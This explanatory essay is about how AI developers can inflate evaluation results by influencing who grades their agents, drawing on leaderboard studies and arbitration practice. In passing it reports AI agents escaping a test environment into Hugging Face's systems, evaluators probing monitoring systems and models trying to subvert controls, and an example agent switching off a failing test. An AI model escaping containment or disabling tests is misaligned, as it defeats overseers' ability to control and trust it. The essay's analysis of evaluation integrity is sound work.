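# Preventing evaluated parties from choosing their own graders: independence rules for AI evaluation panels

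## Who grades AI agents, and what independence means

AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as repairing a software project, with little supervision. Their developers increasingly let outsiders test them, and independence rules for evaluation panels govern who those outsiders are and how much say the developer has in choosing them. Suppose a company submits a coding agent for evaluation. Three judges will each score its work from 0 to 100, and the organiser will publish the average. Before scoring begins, the company asks for a particular engineer to be one of the judges, saying that the engineer knows this kind of agent unusually well.

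The request is a bad one even if the engineer is honest and well qualified. The company gains from a high score and will ask for a judge it expects to give one, so the average reflects the company's choice of judge as well as the agent's quality. Someone who reads only the published number can't tell how much each contributed.

### The parties and the graders

The company in the example is the operator, the party that builds or runs an agent and submits it for evaluation. In frontier AI, which covers the most capable general-purpose systems, the operator is usually the developer. A grader is any person, organisation or AI model whose judgement enters the result, and a grader on a panel is also called a judge. The panel is the set of graders whose scores go into one result. The pool is everyone qualified to sit on the panel, and the appointing body chooses the panel from the pool. In the example,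 the organiser is the appointing body, and the company has asked it to give up one of its three decisions.

Those who read the result, such as customers, insurers, investors and regulators, depend on graders because they can't examine the agent themselves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many of the details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

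Graders are evaluation organisations, individual experts or AI models. The organisations include METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and the British government's AI Security Institute. Individual experts, such as a virologist or a penetration tester, are brought in by an organiser for one job. An AI model used as a grader is called a model judge. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the AI Security Institute, describes using both human experts and models: domain experts write the scoring rubrics, a language model applies them, and the institute calibrates the model against human experts' scores.

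In practice, different kinds of graders work together. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated on site for six days. They had so much material that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes as often unreliable.

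The choice of grader matters more when the grader has more to decide. A multiple-choice test has an answer key, so any two careful graders will give the same score. Open-ended questions give a fuller picture of what a model can do, as the AI Security Institute notes, but someone first has to specify the essential components of a right answer. Some agent tasks have something like an answer key. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the agent either finds a "flag" hidden in a target computer or it doesn't.

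Most real work has no simple check for success. Suppose an agent spends six hours on a codebase, fixes the bug it was assigned, rewrites two modules nobody mentioned and switches off a failing test. Two judges may both read the log correctly and still disagree about whether to credit the initiative or mark down the overreach. OpenAI observes that an agent's performance also depends on its environment and its "harness", the surrounding set-up that shapes how a model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. A judge who sees a poor result therefore has to decide whether the model or the harness caused it.

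Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research distinguishes two jobs that are often both called third-party assessment. The first, which he calls "fact generation", is running tests that produce new facts, as METR does when it measures dangerous capabilities. The second, "evidence analysis", is weighing existing facts, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. He suspects that the skills differ enough that one organisation need not do both. Evidence analysis seems more vulnerable to evaluated parties choosing their own graders, because nearly all of its output is judgement.

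### Independence at five points

A panel is independent to the extent that the evaluated party has no influence over the graders' appointment, pay and access, the rubric, or publication. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) finds that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who runs the tests, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results.

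A grader can be independent in some respects but not others, as in one recent contract. In November 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce agreed to a six-week pilot inside OpenAI to review the company's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail.

| Point of influence | What an operator could do with it | Terms Transluce reports |
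|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Bring in graders it expects to be generous | OpenAI must review and approve the Transluce staff who take part |
| Payment | Hold out the prospect of more work | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing costs, devices and workspace |
| Access | Limit what graders see, and for how long | A handful of models and selected documents; OpenAI decides on requests for more, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined |
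| Rubric | Steer the questions towards its strengths | Transluce reviews selected OpenAI evaluations and may run some of its own on the available models |
| Publication | Delay, cut or withhold findings | Transluce has editorial control; OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay unpublished |

Of the rows here, funding raises the fewest concerns and appointment is one of the weaker ones. A reader who checked only whether OpenAI paid for the work would overestimate its independence.

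The rubric is the easiest point to overlook. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over an evaluation's framework (what counts as harm, which metrics and automated scorers apply) from authority over its content (the tasks and data supplied within a framework that others set). Its main example is a 2025 joint test of AI agents by several national AI safety institutes. Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and annotated test data in Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running the models. No developer was pressuring anyone in that case, but it shows that a grader can take part in an evaluation and have little say in how it works. Adan and colleagues argue that independence also requires the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and institutions that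 last long enough to keep doing so.

Evaluators need expertise as well as independence, and in a small field it is hard to find people with both. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths in their careers with the people they assess. Many experts also own shares in frontier companies. Brundage and colleagues worry that barring all of them would leave too small a pool, and propose that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company under audit while other team members disclose theirs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence as distinct requirements. Its test of independence covers an evaluator's shareholdings and financial or operational dependence. It does not cover who chooses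 the evaluator, and Anthropic made that choice itself.

Impartiality of mind differs from independence because outsiders cannot inspect it, and a judge picked by the operator may be fully impartial. Independence rules deal with arrangements because other people can check those. The rules are needed even when every judge is honest, because honest judges differ in leniency, which is how far a grader's scores lie above the average score the whole pool would give the same work. A judge who awards 80 where the pool would average 70 is ten points lenient on that piece of work. An operator who knows the judges' habits can therefore get higher scores by choosing lenient judges, without corrupting any of them.

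Older fields of inspection classify evaluations by the evaluator's relationship to the product. First-party evaluation is done by the maker, second-party evaluation by someone with an interest in the product, typically a customer, and third-party evaluation by a body that is neither maker nor buyer. Writers on AI use "third-party" more loosely, for almost any organisation outside the developer, including one the developer has invited and contracted. Brundage and colleagues do exclude internal audit departments, which they consider too close to the company to give credible assurance even when the company describes them as independent. They also reserve "audit" for a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party and use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a system, but none of these terms specifies who appointed the grader.

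### Ways to influence who sits on the panel

Selection is any power the operator has to put a named grader, or a preferred mix of graders, on the panel. An operator can do this in the following ways, ordered from the most open to the most hidden.

1. Name a judge. This is the request in the opening example. Everybody can see it, which makes it the easiest to refuse.
2. Ask for a type of judge, for instance "someone who has shipped agents like ours". Telling the appointing body what expertise the work calls for is reasonable. The trouble begins when the description fits only two or three people, or when the operator knows that one type tends to score high.
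3. Approve a shortlist. Somebody else proposes the names, but nobody sits without the operator's consent.
4. Strike names. A strike removes a grader at a party's wish, with no reason required. It looks weaker than choosing, but with a pool of five and a panel of three, an operator with two strikes has chosen the panel.
5. Refuse access. A grader who can't get a login, a security clearance or enough time with the agent can't score it, and the record will show no strike.
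6. Withdraw and resubmit. The operator pulls the agent once it learns who will sit, or sees an early score, and enters again in the hope of a different panel. If only the last result comes out, the earlier attempts vanish.

The last of these is a form of evaluator shopping, which means looking for the grader or published result most favourable to the party being graded. An operator can do this without contacting any judge, for example by commissioning four evaluations and publishing only one.

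Removing a grader can also be proper. A conflict of interest is a tie of money, employment, ownership, rivalry or authorship that gives a grader a stake in the result. The consulting firm Accenture may have such a conflict, because it evaluates Anthropic from inside the company and, as NPR reported, also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other firms. Exclusion for conflict means that someone other than the operator decides to remove a grader on a ground listed in advance and proved with facts.

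Staff approval in the Transluce pilot falls between exclusion and a shortlist veto. Transluce explains that OpenAI can screen staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are respectable grounds, but OpenAI applies them itself. A disagreement over conditions can go to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce calls the committee independent, but it is still part of OpenAI's own structure.

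### The evaluators in late 2026

Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of only a few dozen organisations worldwide. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators still had the same access as ordinary users in December 2025, and the few with more access worked under individually negotiated, confidential contracts.

Embedded assessments have begun to change that. Outside evaluators, usually working in the developer's offices, get access to its internal systems, staff and documents comparable to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues report that METR ran the first in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. After the Hugging Face break-in, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host such evaluators.

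Anthropic went first, in October. Six METR employees now work there with roughly the same access as its in-house risk teams, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. By default, they cannot see customer data, exchanges with lawyers or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes and can demand cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance. An earlier METR and Redwood review at OpenAI placed tighter limits on the evaluators, which suggests that their independence depends heavily on the individual contract. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages while the public received a broad summary, and that the two evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

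OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Transluce, METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire as its four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls. Goodfire's researchers will instead help to debug models during training, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the "primary audience" for this work is OpenAI's own staff.

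Reactions to the programme show that people can approve of the graders and still object to the terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four graders credible and their investigations valuable, but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access OpenAI had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual team members and chooses which employees they may speak to. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) OpenAI responds, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to talk to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

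All of these arrangements rest on agreement between the developer and the evaluator, and no outside body appoints the evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, asks companies to use evaluators that they neither own nor govern and to embed several organisations at once, but the companies would still do the embedding. The main institutional alternative under discussion is the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that a government licenses or approves to check AI systems or developers against set standards. Several American states have started to legislate for IVOs. Kalkar and colleagues judge that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies.

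Readers of an evaluation result can seldom find out how its graders were chosen. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed that every evaluation report carry a standard statement of its context, including how the developer or organiser selected the evaluators and who paid them. They scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to early 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a full one. The "integrity" item, which covers both selection and payment, averaged 0.15, the lowest of the nine they scored. Three reports earned one point and the other seventeen earned none. The scores measure only disclosure, so a panel behind one of those seventeen reports may have been independent, but readers of the report had no way to know.

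## How choosing the grader shifts the grade

Honest judges can differ widely in leniency even when they follow the same written rules. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners trained by Thailand's Bar Council marked the same 15 law essays, using the same questions, model answers and official grading regulation. Their marks agreed closely on two of the three questions. On the third, some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the statute, and the regulation does not specify how to mark that omission. One examiner gave such answers 1 or 2 out of 10, while the other two gave them 6 to 8.

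All three examiners had graded bar exams before, and they marked blind. A candidate who could choose the examiner would still have gained at least four points out of ten without writing a better essay. The sample is small, and a calibration session beforehand would probably have narrowed the gap, but the researchers deliberately held none. The strict examiner was strict only about that one kind of omission, so leniency depends on the work as well as on the judge. An operator usually knows its agent's typical faults better than anyone else, and can look for judges who forgive them.

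### A worked example

A simple model separates the parts of a score:

score = quality + leniency + noise

The quality of a piece of work is the average grade it would get from all the judges who might qualify, and a judge's leniency is how far above that average the judge grades. Noise is whatever would change if the same judge graded the same work on another day. More grading averages out noise, but it averages out leniency only if nobody picked the judges for being lenient.

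Suppose an organiser has a pool of ten judges whose leniency is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The agent's true quality is 60 and the pass mark is 65. The standard deviation is an assumed value, and noise is set to zero to keep the arithmetic simple.

A panel of three drawn at random gives 60 on average. Its standard deviation is 5/√3, or about 2.9 points, so the agent needs a result 1.73 standard deviations above the mean and passes about 4% of the time. (That figure includes the luck of which ten people are in the pool. Measured from the average of those ten, the standard deviation is 2.4 points and the chance of passing about 2%, but the average gains from choosing stay the same.)

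Suppose for now that the operator can choose judges and knows exactly how lenient each one is. Among ten draws from a normal distribution, the largest is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the second largest 1.00 and the third 0.66. The most lenient judge is therefore about 7.7 points generous, and an agent graded by that judge alone gains all 7.7 points. If the operator names one judge on a panel of three, the gain falls to 2.0 points, because that judge's generosity counts for a third of the result and the other two judges come from the remaining nine, who are slightly strict on average. If the operator names all three, the gain is 5.3 points.

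| Panel | Average result | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| One judge at random | 60.0 | 16% |
| The most lenient judge alone | 67.7 | 82% |
| Three judges at random | 60.0 | 4% |
| The most lenient judge and two at random | 62.0 | 11% |
| The three most lenient judges | 65.3 | Just over half |

Naming one judge adds two points to the agent's score, which more than doubles its chance of passing. Publishing the panel's median instead of its average only reduces the gain from 2.0 points to 1.6. A larger pool makes the problem worse when the operator chooses the judge, because it offers more extreme judges. With 20 judges, the most lenient scores about 9.3 points too high.

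Operators have to estimate a judge's leniency from the judge's published scores, articles and talks, or from earlier evaluations of their own. The average gain from choosing judges this way is r times the gain from perfect knowledge, where r is the correlation between estimated and actual leniency. An operator that picks three judges gains about 2.7 points if the correlation is 0.5, and about 1.1 if it is 0.2. Companies that frequently submit agents will tend to have better estimates than newcomers, so a rule that lets everyone choose favours them.

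An operator that chooses its own judge can raise its grade without intending to. If it asks for the judge who best understands its kind of agent, and people who understand that kind of agent also tend to like it, the judge it gets will probably be lenient. Other powers over the panel have a similar effect. Striking strict judges raises the average leniency of those who remain, and an operator that can appeal for a second grading will do so mainly after a low score.

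### Asking for balance or expertise

An operator that can't name judges may ask for a certain mix of them. Suppose the pool of ten has four engineers who build agents and six academic researchers. On average, the engineers grade 3 points too leniently and the academics 2 points too strictly, so their biases cancel out across the pool. The operator asks for a balanced panel with both groups on it.

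Three seats can't be split evenly between engineers and academics, so somebody has to decide which group gets the extra one. Two engineers and an academic raise the grade by 1.3 points on average, while one engineer and two academics lower it by 0.3. Both panels would ordinarily be called balanced, so an operator that chooses between them can gain 1.7 points without naming any graders.

An operator can gain an advantage by choosing which trait a panel of judges must balance. Judges differ in profession, country, age, attitude to AI risk and much else, and a request for balance on any of these will sound reasonable. The operator can pick the trait on which the imbalance in the pool works in its favour. The same applies to a mixed panel of AI models, where a request for variety may bring in a model from the operator's own model family, which could score related models generously.

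An operator's request for graders with particular expertise has the same effect when those graders tend to be more lenient, and it is harder to refuse because the panel may need the expertise. The appointing body can meet that need itself. If it fixes the categories of expertise before it knows who is submitting, gives each category seats in proportion to its share of the pool, and draws names at random within each, the panel's average leniency stays at zero. The request does harm when the operator decides how many seats the expertise gets.

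### Why disclosure does not allow a correction

If a published result comes with a note that the operator chose one of the three judges, a careful customer would want to know how many points to subtract from the score.

In the example, the right average correction is 2.0 points if the operator knew every judge's leniency, 1.0 if its estimates had a correlation of 0.5 with their actual leniency, and zero if it was guessing. With 20 judges in the pool instead of ten, the correction for full knowledge rises to 2.8. If judges differ by 10 points instead of 5, every figure doubles. To choose the right correction, the customer would need to know who was in the pool, how each judge grades this kind of work, and what the operator knew about them. The organiser might publish the list of judges and estimate how each one grades, but only the operator knows what information it had, and it has no reason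 to reveal it.

Subtracting a standard two points from everyone's grade would also be unfair, because it would penalise an operator that named a judge for good reasons without knowing how the judge graded. A well-informed operator with a wide pool would still have an advantage. An organiser could measure the chosen judges' leniency by having the rest of the pool grade the same work, but then it might as well publish the average of all ten grades.

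Disclosure is still worth having because it lets customers give the result less weight or ignore it. But they can't work out what score they would have seen from a panel the evaluated party didn't choose.

### Tailoring the agent to known judges

An operator that had no say in choosing the panel can still raise its score by learning early who the judges are. Suppose one judge has written at length about agents that change files nobody asked them to touch. The operator adds an instruction to leave other files alone, and its score rises. Customers get a more careful agent if the instruction stays in the product, but if it is only in the version submitted for grading, the judges have graded an agent that customers can't buy. Random appointment keeps operators from choosing lenient judges, but it prevents this tailoring only if operators must also finalize their submissions before learning who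 will grade them.

The best evidence on tailoring comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public leaderboard where anyone can enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous answers from different models. Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry statistical model. Developers can't choose the voters, but Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers can learn the voters' tastes, because a developer whose model takes part in many comparisons sees many of their prompts. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, shared 29.7%.

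To measure how much such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small language model identically, except that 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples came from the Arena. They then compared each copy with a Meta model of similar size on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the site. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the 30% copy won 42.7% and the 70% copy won 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Training on Arena data therefore more than doubled the win rate on ArenaHard without raising the MMLU score.

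Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test graded by an AI model, so the result doesn't carry over to its human voters. That limits what we can conclude about the public leaderboard, but the experiment is still reasonably good evidence of tailoring in general, because the developer had examples of what the test would reward, trained on them, and improved mainly on that test. Singh and colleagues also found that 7.3% of the Arena prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

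A more public case came in April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models. The version of Llama 4 Maverick it had entered on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI. Arena complained that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the public version of the model as a separate entry. Under Arena's current rules, a developer that wants a score listed before a model's full public release must confirm in writing that it intends to release the model that was tested.

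### Publishing the best of several results

An operator can shift the grade without influencing who sits on a panel by getting several evaluations and choosing the best result, much as a bond issuer might shop for a credit rating. In the worked example, suppose ten separate random panels each grade the agent. Each panel is fair and has a 4% chance of passing it. The best of the ten results averages about 64.4, and the chance that at least one panel passes the agent is about 35%.

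Some of this inflation arises even when nobody hides anything. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) studies the "winner's curse" on AI leaderboards, where the top-scoring model is usually both good and lucky. To estimate the luck, the researchers repeatedly drew smaller samples of a benchmark's tasks, re-ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set. They then scaled the excess down to match the full number of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, two of 173 models tied for first with 79.2%, and the researchers estimated the inflation at 0.9 percentage points. The benchmark's record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

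Xu and colleagues could make this correction because the losing scores were public. Singh and colleagues' main complaint in *The Leaderboard Illusion* was that private testing hides such scores. Their study drew on about two million comparisons and covered 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Chatbot Arena let developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels, and the study found that some developers tested many variants at once and made public only the one they preferred. For January to March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

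The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average rating of 1200 and recorded how the best rating rose with the number tested. They report the result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena replied that the gain depends entirely on how widely the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. That criticism is right, so the simulation is best read as an illustration of the mechanism. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

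The researchers also tried this on the real site. They entered the same model twice under different labels and got ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1097 and 1059 with nine models in between. Arena pointed out that the identical pair's ratings fell within each other's margins of error, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. But an operator that can discard the lower result can benefit from noise too. Two pairs are too few to establish how large the typical gain is. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge in the paper.

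Arena's strongest reply is that voting continues after a model is released. Nobody selected these new votes, so the part of the model's rating that was due to luck fades. If a variant keeps its high rating, voters really do prefer it, and Arena thinks helping developers find that variant is a good thing. This reply addresses the concern about noise, but not whether the winning variant was tailored to the voters or how many variants failed. In an earlier reply, Arena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model the developer releases. That reply disappointed Willison, who thought it missed the point because a developer that can quietly withdraw dozens of entries has every reason to game the system. An expert panel has no equivalent of the new votes, because three judges grade an agent once and the score is final.

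Singh and colleagues also call the practice an unstated policy. Arena answers that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* did describe testing such models anonymously. But Arena also promised in its reply to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the older rules had left this unclear.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to set a public limit on private testing, for instance three variants at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Under *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's policy in force in October 2026, developers may still test as many variants as the system's capacity allows. They receive the results privately and can withdraw a model during testing. Arena still gives them conversation data from these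 tests to help them improve their models.

Arena now marks a model's score as preliminary if the votes were cast before the model's release, until enough new votes arrive. In its 2025 reply, Arena had specified 2,000 new votes and limited the rule to developers that had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current text drops the ten-model threshold but does not specify how many new votes are enough. Once the test of a public model has begun, nobody can pause or stop it, and Arena releases the score at the end. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records changes in method as well as new entries.

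Yang and Chen (2026) conclude in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that an outsider can't correct for hidden variants statistically without knowing how many variants the developer tried and how similar they were, which the developer doesn't disclose. Near-identical variants succeed and fail on the same questions, so trying many of them gives the developer fewer chances of a lucky score than trying as many unrelated ones. In their illustrations, picking the best of 27 related variants requires the same statistical correction as picking the best of between 5 and 19 unrelated ones.

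They calculated how many hidden variants a published lead could withstand, depending on how similar the variants were. For example, a lead might hold up against as many as 17 hidden variants if every pair had a correlation of at least 0.56. They applied the method to 394 claims that one model outranked the next on another public leaderboard. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to be statistically convincing even if the developer had tested nothing in private. Hidden selection therefore matters mainly for the few larger leads.

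### The case for party-appointed judges

International arbitration, a respected way for companies and states to settle disputes outside the courts, lets interested parties choose their judges. Each side typically appoints one arbitrator, and the parties or their two appointees then agree on a chair. The practice is old and popular. In a 2017 survey by the law firm Berwin Leighton Paisner, 79% of respondents felt that appointing an arbitrator gave a party more confidence in the process, and 66% wanted to keep the system.

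Critics, including several leading arbitrators, want to stop parties from appointing their own arbitrators. They argue that an arbitrator who hopes for future appointments has a financial reason to please the party that appointed them, and that each side will pick someone sympathetic because it fears the other side will. They can also cite cases such as a dispute between Canadian investors and the United States. The arbitrator appointed by the United States later said that, before he accepted, officials had warned him that losing the case could mean losing the North American trade agreement.

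Rogers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality*, makes the strongest case for keeping party-appointed arbitrators. She observes that every arbitrator has biases, including those appointed by a neutral institution. Tribunals also suffer from groupthink, because arbitrators value civility and consensus and may fail to raise obvious objections. One known remedy is a devil's advocate, a member whose duty is to challenge whatever the others agree on. Rogers argues that a party's appointee already does this job by testing the majority's reasoning, and also brings an understanding of the party's legal culture and offsets the arbitrator chosen by the other side.

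Rogers is also sceptical of the statistics used against party appointment. Albert Jan van den Berg, an arbitrator, found that nearly all dissents by party-appointed arbitrators in investment cases favoured the party that had appointed them. In a similar study, Sergio Puig, a legal scholar, found that 65% favoured the appointing party, 35% were unclear and none went against it. Rogers objects that both men counted every separate opinion as a dissent, including those that agreed with the outcome. Separate opinions were also uncommon, as about 78% of the decisions in van den Berg's sample and about 83% in Puig's were unanimous.

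Dissents can't show whether appointment changes how arbitrators think, because parties may choose people who already agree with them. Puig and Anton Strezhnev tried to separate the effect of appointment from prior agreement in an experiment published in 2017. As Rogers describes it, volunteers acted as arbitrators and decided how the parties should share a case's costs. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to be told that one party had appointed them, that the other party had, that they had been chosen by a neutral method, or that the method was unknown. Volunteers who believed that a party had appointed them made cost rulings more favourable to that party. Puig and Strezhnev call this affiliation bias.

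The legal scholar Susan Franck and colleagues argue that the experiment failed to account for how costs are awarded in real cases, where winning investors usually recover theirs and winning states usually don't. Random assignment should deal with much of that problem, since this pattern would affect volunteers in every group. Their other objection seems harder to answer. Someone who spends half an hour on a hypothetical case may behave differently from an arbitrator who spends two or three years on a real one, and an arbitrator's professional pride or fear for their reputation could cancel the effect of being appointed. Rogers calls the study important because it suggests that appointment alone can sway a decision even when very little is at stake.

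For AI panels, affiliation bias would add a further term to the model, because the operator would gain from the judge's knowledge of who had requested them as well as from the judge's existing leniency. Even an operator that picked a judge at random would then get a slightly more lenient grade, provided the judge knew who had picked them. One experiment about legal costs is not enough to estimate the size of this effect in AI evaluation, but it does give an appointing body a reason to keep judges from learning whether anyone requested them.

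### Judging without an opposing party

Rogers's defence depends on there being two sides. In the worked example, if the operator names the most lenient of the ten judges, an opponent names the strictest, and the organiser draws the third at random, the first two judges' 7.7-point errors cancel and the panel's average is back at 60. In a real arbitration, the chair's vote generally decides the case when the two appointees disagree. If there is no opponent and that seat is also filled at random, the operator keeps its two-point gain.

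An agent evaluation normally has no opposing side to appoint graders of its own. The people who would lose from an inflated score, such as customers, insurers and the public, are not parties to it.

Defenders of party appointment also argue that partisanship corrects itself, because colleagues stop listening to an arbitrator who behaves like an advocate. That works only if judges have to persuade one another. On a three-judge panel that averages separate scores, a partisan judge controls a third of the result even if the others disregard their views. Such a panel doesn't have much groupthink either, since the judges never have to agree. If the judges do deliberate, the organiser can make one of them devil's advocate and rotate the duty, as the remedy was designed to work. A judge named by the operator would be an odd choice for the role, because they have little reason to challenge a consensus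 that the agent is excellent.

The argument for giving the operator a representative on the panel is better. Judges who have never run an agent may mistake a sensible precaution for a failure, and the operator is well placed to notice. But it can share what it knows without having a vote, by explaining the design in writing, answering questions and pointing out factual errors before the result is final.

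Arbitration depends on the losing side paying voluntarily, so it makes sense to care whether the parties trust the tribunal. Even there, Rogers finds this defence inadequate because it neglects everyone else with an interest in the outcome. An AI evaluation result is produced mainly for outsiders, and an operator's confidence in the judges it chose gives them no reassurance.

An organiser could supply the opposing party that the evaluation lacks by letting an insurers' association or a consumer group name one judge. The two appointments would cancel out only if both sides knew the judges equally well. If the operator's estimates of leniency had a correlation of 0.8 with the judges' actual leniency and the consumer group's had a correlation of 0.3, the agent would still gain about one point on average. The consumer group would need a file on every judge in the pool to remove this advantage,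 whereas a random draw removes it without anyone having to know how the judges grade.

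## How exclusion for conflict differs from selection

A random draw will sometimes seat a judge who shouldn't be grading the agent, such as an employee of a competitor. The organiser must be able to remove that judge, and the operator will often be the first to notice the conflict. But an operator that gets a judge removed has changed the panel, much as it would by choosing one.

Removing a judge counts as exclusion for conflict, and not as selection, if it passes four tests:

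1. The organiser published the ground for removal before the operator submitted its agent.
2. The ground concerns the judge's ties, such as a job, a shareholding or a lawsuit, and not how severely the judge will probably grade.
3. Someone other than the operator decides whether the facts support the ground.
4. The operator has no say in who takes the empty seat.

If the organiser listed the grounds for exclusion after drawing the panel, the operator could lobby for a ground that fit the judge it feared. Ties are suitable grounds because the organiser can check them in documents, without guessing at anyone's state of mind. An operator that ruled on its own objections would presumably uphold them.

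The rule about who fills an empty seat is easy to forget. Suppose that, in the worked example with ten judges, the organiser rightly removes one of the three it has drawn, then lets the operator name the substitute. The operator can pick the most lenient of the seven judges still available, which adds about 2.3 points to the average result. Naming a judge before the draw would add only 2.0 points, because after the draw the most lenient judge may already be on the panel, and the operator can then add the next most lenient.

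### Five requests

An operator's objection to a judge who works for a rival is sound because the organiser can confirm the employment in minutes, and nobody has to know how the judge grades. The only difficulty is defining "rival" beforehand, since almost every large technology company now sells some kind of AI. A rule that excludes anyone "employed within the past two years by a company that sells an agent for the same work" leaves less to argue about than one that excludes anyone "employed by a competitor".

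A judge who holds shares in the operator should be excluded, but the operator will seldom ask for this because that judge profits from a high score. Any system that waits for complaints has this weakness. If half the pool has some small tie to the operator or its rivals, the operator could report only the strict judges' ties. Each removal would be justified, but together they would let the operator shape the panel as if it could strike judges without giving a reason. The organiser can prevent this by checking every judge against every ground for exclusion itself, before the operator sees any names.

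An evaluated party should not be able to exclude a judge for giving an earlier version of its agent a low grade, because that is an objection to the judge's severity. The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar view of court judges in *Liteky v. United States* (1994). It held that a judge's rulings almost never show bias by themselves, and that the same judge may hear successive cases against one defendant.

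Arbitrators and lawyers still disagree about whether having decided a similar case is grounds for removing an arbitrator. FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers and runs the arbitration of their disputes with customers, says it removes an arbitrator for bias only if the bias is "definite and capable of reasonable demonstration" (FINRA, 2026). PIABA, an association of investors' lawyers, complains in its letter *Improper Application of FINRA Rule 12407(a)* (2026) that FINRA removes arbitrators merely for having decided an earlier case about the same broker or investment. PIABA contrasts this with *Morgan Keegan v. Smythe* (2014), in which a brokerage tried to remove two arbitrators who had ruled against it in very similar cases. FINRA refused, and a Tennessee appeals court later called the brokerage's claim of bias speculative.

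PIABA argues that each such removal gives the brokerage an extra strike, and that arbitrators learn from it not to award damages if they want more work. Such removals also favour firms that appear in case after case, because a customer with a single claim has no earlier panel to complain about. PIABA's members gain if arbitrators who award damages stay on the lists, so its account of FINRA's practice is that of an interested party. But its reasoning would apply equally to an AI company that submits a new version every few months.

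An organiser worried that judges will defend their earlier grades can bar everyone who graded a previous version. This rule removes generous judges as well as harsh ones, and the organiser can publish it in advance.

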